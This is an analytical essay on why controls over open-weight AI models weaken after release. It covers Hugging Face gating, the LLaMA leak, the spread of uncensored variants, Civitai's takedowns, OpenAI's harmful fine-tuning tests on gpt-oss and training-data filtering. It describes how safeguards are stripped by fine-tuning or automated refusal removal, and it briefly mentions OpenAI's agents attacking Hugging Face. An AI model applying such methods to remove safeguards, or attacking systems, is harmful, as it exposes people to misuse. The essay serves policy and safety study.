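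Approval covers only Hana, not her university, but it can cover many models. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that a paying organisation can group its models behind one request, and that approval extends to models the organisation adds later. This saves time, but the organisation may be approving Hana for a more dangerous model than any it has released so far.

To download the files with a program, Hana needs an access token, a string of characters that identifies her account. The author can export a list of all applicants with their names, email addresses, request statuses and dates, but the list does not show what Hana does with the model.

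Publishers of gated models can also block users in the European Union, whom Hugging Face identifies by IP address. This block only roughly matches Meta's EU exclusion for multimodal models, which depends on where a person lives or a company is based. An engineer who lives in Lyon could download the model while visiting Boston, but the block would stop an employee of a Boston company who was travelling in the EU.

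The author can withdraw Hana's access at any time and without notice, but this only stops her from downloading the files again. The cloud company Exoscale, for example, needs a customer's token only once, to import a gated model, and then runs its own stored copy. If Meta withdrew Hana's access after the import, her model on Exoscale would presumably keep working.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) called gating an unreliable technical mechanism for downloadable models, because a developer cannot fully monitor whether researchers share their login details or the weights with others. The paper still considered gating a useful barrier. It appeared in February 2023, the same month Meta used gating to release a language model that many people wanted.

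### The LLaMA leak

Meta's first LLaMA models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and outperformed GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered them on 24 February 2023 to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. Meta hoped that outside researchers would study problems such as bias and false statements, which they could not do properly without the weights.

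The LLaMA models leaked about a week after Meta began offering gated access. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user called "llamanon" posted the smallest and largest models on the anonymous forum 4chan on Thursday 2 March. CyberScoop dates the post to the Friday. The user shared them as a torrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it to each other, so no central site has to store it. Somebody then proposed on Meta's GitHub page that Meta add the torrent link there. Other users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

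Meta did not deny the leak. Boughedda of Investing.com quotes its statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta also started sending takedown requests. Vice reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had posted a staff notice about Meta's request to remove one user's copy.

The best-documented removal request went to GitHub on 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), Meta claimed to own copyright in the material, which is legally doubtful for weights. Meta also alleged that all or most of the project's forks, the copies users make in their own accounts, infringed as much as the original. Since the project's network also contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

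One letter thus dealt with 403 repositories, far more than Meta could have achieved by suing their owners. But GitHub could only trace copies made with its fork function, not files that someone had downloaded and uploaded as a new project. No company could remove the torrents, and CyberScoop described the model as easily available through several of them. The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder to find for people who did not use torrents, and may have warned companies against building on it, but they did not restore Meta's control over who had it.

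The number of people admitted matters a great deal to a gate like this. Suppose that each approved researcher has a 0.5% chance of passing the files on, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then:

- With 20 researchers: 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%.
- With 1,000 researchers: 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%.

The 0.5% is invented, but almost any realistic figure leads to the same problem. Manual approval can protect an early model that a developer shares with a few testers, which Hugging Face gives as a common use of gating, but it is much less likely to protect a model meant for a whole research field.

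### Copies without the gate

Meta still gates its Llama models on Hugging Face. Unlike the first LLaMA licence, the later ones allow redistribution, so others can share ungated copies without breaching the licence. The gate now serves mainly to record who downloads the models from Meta's own repositories.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* estimates that gated models made up only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, based on a sample of the most popular models. Models that only required users to accept conditions accounted for 2.4 percentage points, and models that also required them to share information accounted for the other 1.2. The study finds that gating has become more common than in earlier years as a whole, although the share of downloads from models that only required accepting conditions fell from 3.3% in 2024.

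Nobody appears to have published a measure of how often gated models reappear without a gate, as plain copies or quantized versions, and the evidence so far is indirect. A first estimate should be possible, because many uploaders name the parent model and the hub shows which models are gated.

Some users waiting for access to gated models are advised to use ungated copies instead. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user complained that requests for several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models had gone unanswered, and another participant suggested finding an ungated version, such as those from Unsloth AI. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user whom Meta had approved on its own site but not on Hugging Face received similar advice.

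Download figures suggest that many people take this route, though not necessarily to avoid a gate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks the most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A quantized copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model is in the top ten, with 1.0% of downloads, and Meta's original is not. The ranking does not show whether the copy had a gate, and people would want smaller files even if Meta removed its own. Three organisations that mainly repackage models accounted for over 22% of downloads in that period.

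The closest thing to a count of surviving copies is for models modified to remove refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 such originals on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 per original. The ratio varies widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Deleting an original would therefore often leave several copies on the same site.

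10a Labs did not record which of these models were gated, but gating the original appears to do little to prevent such variants. In its data, about 57% of the models derived from Western ones, and Llama accounted for 52% of the Western entries whose base was known. Llama, which Meta gates, was therefore the source of roughly 30% of the whole collection. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the entries and no person checked a sample. They also include duplicates of the same file uploaded to different pages.

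Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while at least 1,055 accounts produced originals. 10a Labs infers that a change affecting a few repackagers would reduce supply more than the same effort against producers. One of the three accounts, which had uploaded 936 of the copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Checking whether anyone replaced them would help test that inference, but 10a Labs had finished collecting data by then.

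### Who bears the cost of a gate

A gate has some value even when copies are easy to find. It stops curious people who will not fill in a form. It gives the developer email addresses, so that it can warn users about a flaw or a change in the terms. It also provides evidence that Hana saw and accepted the licence, which would help in a contract claim against her. Automatic approval provides all of these benefits, and the developer needs manual approval only to turn away a particular person.

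Gated access mostly burdens people who follow the rules. *When Models Meet Users* examined user discussions and found 85 about access requests, compared with 61 about how to call a model from code and five about licensing terms. Access is therefore a common practical obstacle, but these counts cannot establish how often requests fail, because people whom a developer admits at once have no reason to start a discussion.

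A rejected applicant has little recourse. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart publicly asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, a model for analysing images. The user listed an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, said the model was for robotics research, and asked whether Meta needed more information. Meta may have had a good reason to refuse, such as export rules, but the applicant evidently did not know it. Hugging Face is unlikely to help. A forum participant explained in the Llama 3.3 thread that it does not normally intervene and that the model's author decides.

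Someone who plans to misuse a popular model can state a false purpose when requesting access or download a copy elsewhere. An honest researcher may need the official version, because a quantized copy can behave differently and a reviewer may ask where the weights came from. Automatic approval seems better for a model whose licence allows redistribution, since it keeps the access records and avoids the delay. Manual approval is easier to justify while few people have the weights and the licence forbids sharing them.

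### How hubs decide what to remove

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* examined incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These hubs give hundreds of thousands of people easy access to models, including people with harmful or illegal aims. Models are harder to moderate than photos, which a moderator can judge by looking at them, because the harm a model does depends on how people use it. For example, a stalker might make pornography with the same adapter that a family uses to put a relative's face on a birthday card.

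Under its rules on AI tools, GitHub considers how the owner has configured and marketed a project, what the documentation contains and which sites it links to. This lets GitHub treat a research tool differently from a similar program advertised for abuse. It also gives people with bad intentions a reason to describe their projects in neutral words.

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, private information about others and material that infringes intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Copyright owners can send takedown notices to a dedicated address. ConductAtlas does not list removing a model's refusals among the banned categories, which would help explain why 10a Labs found thousands of models on the site with their refusals removed. A developer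 who objects to one of these models would probably have to complain about copyright or a breach of the licence.

When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers alternatives to deletion: showing it less often in feeds, asking the owner to make it private, putting it behind a gate or disabling access. A gate can thus be a moderation measure as well as an author's choice. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, notes that Hugging Face's policy sets no notice period before these measures. A business whose software loads a model from the hub at each startup could therefore lose access without warning, even if somebody else uploaded the model and broke the rules.

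Enforcement has been much weaker than the rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported dozens of models on the site whose file names advertised pornographic images of female celebrities. A keyword search could have found those. Another model had a harmless name but was in a directory full of models for pornography, so a moderator would have had to look at the rest of the directory to identify it.

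Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the applications that run on its site, because their users send requests through the hub. For *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), AI Forensics investigated widely used Spaces and created some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checks on their output. Bouchaud and Semenzin caution that a language model did part of the classification and that they left out private and gated Spaces. Even so, 3% is very low given that the hub could require a filter, as providers of closed models do.

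### Counting deepfake variants

The largest known removal of variants followed years of growth in models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured that growth on Hugging Face and Civitai. It used the models' public metadata, such as names, tags and download counts. This method did not require generating any images, but it could miss a model whose uploader had disguised its subject.

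*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), a summary by Russell and Mittelstadt, reports nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The variants had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. The overwhelming majority depicted women. Not all the people were famous, and some had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

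Many of the variants were LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion or Flux. Hawkins and colleagues report that making such an adapter can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a well-equipped hobbyist may own. A determined person can therefore make another variant after a hub removes one, but removal does stop people who could not or would not make their own. The 430 downloads for each upload suggest that this second group is much larger.

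### Civitai's ban and the payment companies

Civitai had allowed models of real people while forbidding sexual images of them. In 2025 it came under pressure from card payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped uploaders from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made models of real people harder to find.

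This did not satisfy the processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would lose card payments on 23 May. Users could then no longer start memberships or buy "Buzz", the currency they spend on generating images. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing all models and images of real people. It said that the removal was required for continuing talks with specialist payment companies and had to be finished that week. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

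The ban on models depicting real people covered private individuals as well as celebrities, and innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. Even a model for putting a footballer on a birthday card had to be removed. Such a broad ban is unfair to harmless users, but much easier to enforce than a rule about purpose, because a moderator only has to decide whether the model depicts a real person.

The Oxford study had come out two weeks earlier, and the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) welcomed the ban. The study may have added to the pressure, but Civitai's notice did not give it as a reason. The notice also did not mention any complaint from the developers of the base models, some of whose licences already forbade such images. The payment companies succeeded because they could cut off the site's income within days and did not need to identify any uploaders.

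Many creators took their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. That July, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Other models went to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 re-uploads using a list that researchers had compiled. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

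Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so up to a tenth of them had reappeared on Hugging Face alone. The total across all sites must be higher, and private copies cannot be counted. But a model on Hugging Face may reach fewer people than it did on Civitai, where users could browse models by subject and try them on the page. The ban clearly scattered the collection and probably reduced casual use, but no published figure compares downloads before and after the move, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

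Payment pressure may work less well on Hugging Face, which does not appear to depend on individuals who pay to generate images. Its policy, the law, its reputation with business customers and the wishes of its owner are more likely to matter.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September that Nvidia, the chip company he runs, had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, noted that the deal still needed regulatory approval.

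Neither account mentions a change to the rules on gating or removal. Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. These promises concern competition, the main worry when rumours of the deal began. According to Lilly, Huang also thought Nvidia could help with the platform's safety and model testing, but he did not announce a specific measure.

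Nvidia has reasons to keep the hub permissive. It sells the processors used to train and run variants and, by its own account, is the hub's largest contributor of open models and data. But a company of its size also has more to lose from a scandal over abusive models, and more money to spend on moderators. It could also use the hub's position more forcefully than an independent owner would, since the hub hosts more than 3 million models. Delangue once called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, and in 2025 he turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia.

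## Why controls weaken once weights are released

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still write a licence, gate its own downloads and ask a hub to remove a variant. All of these work less well than control of a closed model, for six reasons:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can change them.
2. Changing a model costs little compared with training it.
3. Nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.
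4. The developer cannot see the changes people make in private.
5. A sanction works only on someone the developer can find.
6. One person who breaks the terms can supply everyone else.

The first and third premises are almost certain. The second is weaker for the largest models, and the fifth gives little protection to a company with assets and customers. The argument is therefore strongest for small models and for people with few assets or customers to lose.

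### Changing a model

On a hosted service, the provider decides which training jobs to run. Someone who holds the weights runs the training program themselves, so the developer cannot refuse. OpenAI tested what such training could do to gpt-oss, a language model it was about to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that after further training the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

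A developer can try to build a model whose protections survive further training, but most attempts have failed quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier protections within several hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights), and often fewer. The paper's own method lasted much longer.

In their experiments, they attacked a model with 6.9 billion weights by training it for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, using 305 million tokens of text. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. For the most advanced models, the original training can cost billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

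Removing a model's refusals also requires less skill than it did, because a tool automated the process in November 2025. 10a Labs counted an average of about 89 new models a month with their refusals removed in the 22 months before then, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. People used the tool to make 54% of the new models in early 2026. That is not quite enough to explain the whole increase, but some of the models with no recorded method may also have been made with it.

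Kimi K3 is the best example of a model with released weights that is too expensive for a hobbyist to train. Just holding its 1.56-terabyte file in memory would take 65 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, and training takes even more memory.

However, hobbyists can rent the machines from a company that may not know which model they are training, and an adapter reduces the number of weights they have to train. They can also choose a smaller model. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. Size therefore gives the most capable open-weight models some protection, but it gives the rest hardly any.

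### Recalling the copies

Supporters and critics of open weights agree that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting such models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes on the company's website that developers cannot withdraw weights after release.

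Hubs can still limit future downloads of a model because so much of the traffic passes through them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) calls Hugging Face the "primary destination" for open models and attributes more than 3 billion downloads to about 1,500 models it tracked between November 2023 and March 2026. Bhandari, Chen and Gao's *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports even more concentrated demand, with 249 of 714,018 models accounting for 80% of downloads. In a separate sample of 4,121 base models, 52 accounted for 80% of the fine-tunes.

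A hub could thus disrupt most downloads by removing a few hundred models. But the developers of most of these models want people to use them, so the figures are little help in judging how easily a hub could suppress unsanctioned variants. Removal also doesn't delete the copies people already have, and they can upload them again, as they did after the LLaMA leak.

Developers can't recall a released model to repair it. If Meta found a flaw in a Llama model, it could replace the file on its own page, but every fine-tune would keep the flaw until its maker redid the fine-tuning on the corrected version. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models that had been modified at least twice, so a correction might have to pass through several people who have never dealt with Meta.

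### Private changes and tests of origin

Anthropic recently found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen their requests.

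Once people publish a disguised variant, tests of origin such as *modelDNA* can sometimes identify the model it came from. If someone modifies Llama so that it no longer refuses requests and uploads the result as an original work, comparing its weights with Llama's can reveal the source even if the name, licence and description are false.

The test requires the weights of both models, so it works on an upload to Hugging Face but not on a file on a private computer or a variant that a company offers only through an API. It also would not identify the teacher of a distilled model. Establishing parentage is only the first step in proving a breach, because many licences allow modification. The test is most useful when a developer or hub already suspects a particular upload, and less useful for estimating how many variants exist.

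### Who can be punished

The fifth premise fits anonymous uploaders, but many people who modify models work for companies that are easy to find. In 2026 two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, they wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. Such a letter is hard for Anysphere to ignore, but it would probably never reach the pseudonymous maker of an uncensored Qwen.

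Moonshot AI requires larger hosts of Kimi K3 to sign an agreement, which could also make it easier for the US government to restrict those hosts, according to the blog Interconnected. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading an open-weight model as receiving "information", which could be exempt from controls on transactions. A signed contract is much harder to describe as information. If the government put Moonshot AI on a sanctions list, an American host could no longer do business with it.

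Companies with assets have good reasons to obey license terms, which keeps risky variants out of many commercial products. The terms do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a person planning a crime doesn't need a contract with a cloud company and has already accepted a greater legal risk than a lawsuit from Meta.

### One defector among 10,000 holders

Suppose 10,000 people hold a model's weights and its developer forbids them to publish a version without refusals. Each person independently complies with probability 0.999. The chance that all of them comply is:

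0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

The chance that nobody breaks the rule is about 1 in 22,000. On average, ten people would break it, although each was very likely to obey it. The table gives the chance that nobody does for other numbers of holders and rates of compliance.

| Holders | Each complies with probability 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
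| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |

If 10,000 people or organisations hold a model's weights, each would have to comply with the licence with a probability of about 0.99993 for there to be an even chance that all of them comply. No licence is likely to achieve this, and popular models have far more than 10,000 holders.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, so it leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. One is that a single event can influence everyone. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a court declares the licence void. If it does, each person complies with probability 0.9; otherwise, everyone complies. The average person still complies with probability 0.999, but the chance that everyone complies is now about 99%.

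The other effect comes from differences between people. If 9,990 holders would never break the rule and ten certainly would, the average chance of compliance is again 0.999, but the chance that everyone complies is zero. As long as people decide separately and the average stays the same, differences between them lower the chance of full compliance below the 0.00005 in the original calculation.

Differences between people probably matter more in practice. A company lawyer is much more likely to comply than someone who downloads a model specifically to remove its refusals. 10a Labs found more than 1,000 accounts publishing models with refusals removed, and 61% of them had published only one. Not all of these people are defectors in the calculation's sense, because some started from models whose licences allow the change. But many people are clearly willing to make and share these variants.

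Whether one uncensored model can supply everyone depends on how easy it is to use. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. One family of models powers 499 of them, or 30%, mainly because a popular program for running models on home computers offers it by default.

The same data give hubs a reason to act anyway. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began while models were becoming easier to install, months before automation increased the supply of uncensored models. Many developers evidently take what is convenient. Removing the convenient copies could therefore reduce use even if others remain, but it would do little to stop someone who is prepared to search.

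### How many models have lost their safeguards

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 all found thousands of models without safeguards on Hugging Face, but they counted different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models. 10a Labs' later search covered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and included compressed copies, merges and datasets. CBS News searched for a single term for models with their safeguards removed. 10a Labs also cites a 2025 count by Sokhansanj.

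| Source | Entries | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | uncensored language models, with creation dates up to March 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | uncensored models |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges, 178 datasets |
| CBS News | more than 8,000 | results for one search term |

The counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. The differences between them do not establish a trend, although both large studies found growth within their own data. Lin and colleagues report that the number of newly created models rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025.

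Lin and colleagues found that less than 2% of the language models they searched on the hub were uncensored. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, however, which implies about 179 million in all. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million, so the top ten account for at least 14% of that total, and a typical model probably has far fewer downloads than the average. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one program can fetch the same file many times.

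A model may also be less permissive than its label suggests. In Sokhansanj's tests, as 10a Labs reports them, uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. Of the applications it found that use these models, 10a Labs classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for generating malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The 25% is a rough estimate because a language model did the sorting.

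Hugging Face had labeled 16.5% of the models in Lin and colleagues' study "not for all audiences", a label that warns visitors but does not remove the model.

### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

A model that answers every question is dangerous only if its answers can help someone cause harm. OpenAI therefore had to consider how capable someone could make gpt-oss after its release, as well as whether they could remove its refusals. To investigate this, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models for harmful use in biology and cybersecurity.

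They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They compared the result with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

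| Area | Result for the harmful fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Biology, four internal tests | one point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
| Biology, outside tests by SecureBio | similar to o3 on average, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | below human experts |
| Professional-level hacking contests | slightly above the original gpt-oss, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
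| Simulated network attacks | no successes without hints, the same as every other model in the test |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and kept the harmful versions private.

These tests are more informative than the usual measure of how often a released model refuses, because they show what an attacker could turn it into. They also suggest that removing safeguards does not always create a serious new danger, since other open-weight models at the time already offered most of this model's abilities.

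OpenAI had a commercial interest in a favourable result, though, and its researchers (Wallace and colleagues) acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might do more. They used fairly little training data and simple software tools. An attacker could also add back some of the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models for harm.

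The result also applies to only one model, from 2025. Kimi K3 is much larger, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes it as approaching the performance of the best American models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

Risk can build up when developers judge a new model only against existing ones. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, each release looks acceptable by comparison, but after ten of them the danger may be far greater, and no one can withdraw the earlier models. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

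### Training that resists tampering

Refusals are easy to remove because the withheld knowledge remains in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data with a list of key terms taken from papers on risky biology. One version excluded every document that contained at least two of those terms, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In another, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training required.

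The researchers then trained several models from scratch and tested them on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and about as well on unrelated subjects. They still lacked most of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier methods withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

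The protection also survived harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models' scores on the risky questions did not improve. The same fine-tuning quickly undid a rival method that disrupts a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model do not want to weaken its protection.

Filtering has clear limits:

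- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for example through a search tool. Adding the rival method helped with this, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied information.
- The experiments covered only models with 6.9 billion weights, which had not learned to hold conversations. The multiple-choice questions measured factual knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack.
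- Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text can still learn to produce it fairly easily.

An attacker can also train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle, since the public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be harder to collect, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

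OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. The two results are compatible because a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it, so removing nearly all of them may have a much larger effect than removing many.

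Unlike the other controls, filtering training data doesn't depend on the cooperation of people who download the model. It does depend on other developers, because an attacker can use an equally capable model that a competitor released without filtering. The defector problem therefore returns among developers, though there are far fewer of them than downloaders and governments know who they are.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

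Released weights became a political issue in July 2026, when Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and about two dozen others published the *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* letter, which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

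The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It argued that such models lower costs, let customers keep control of their data and allow many researchers to find flaws. It also said that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. A recent case supported this last point. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the hub defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*.

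Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer to decline. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, Amodei replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He thought a ban on use by American companies would miss the people he worried about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The fifth premise applies here to governments, because such a ban would mainly affect companies that already obey the law.

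Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that an attacker might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

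Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models, while Anthropic earns its money from a closed model and would benefit from stricter treatment of its open competitors. Neither side has settled whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Hugging Face case is a single example from cybersecurity, and Amodei's example from biology is a forecast.

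Amodei's case for testing before release follows more directly from the third premise. The developer of an open model has to find mistakes before release because it can't correct them afterwards, as the developer of a closed model can. A useful test would also have to cover harmful fine-tunes, as OpenAI's did. The main difficulty is that every country with capable developers, including China, would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests.

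Around the start of August, US officials completed a framework under which developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it applies to closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempts open ones made by US companies. The exemption leaves out the models whose release nobody can reverse. It makes more sense if American open models remain well behind closed ones. More than two months after completing the framework, the administration had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that its coverage was unclear.

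After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. A developer could use one on its own servers, but someone who had downloaded the weights could presumably run them with software that ignored it. Export controls face a similar problem. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

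A law requiring a licence to publish weights would act before release, when control is still possible, but it might conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building constitutional protections into any such law. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* opposes restrictions more broadly and describes them as a greater danger than the models.

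By late November 2026, US officials had talked of sanctions against Chinese AI companies since July but had taken no punitive action. On 24 November, a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Officials were also discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The rule would apply to Airbnb, which runs its customer service agent on Qwen, but not to a person who runs an uncensored Qwen at home.
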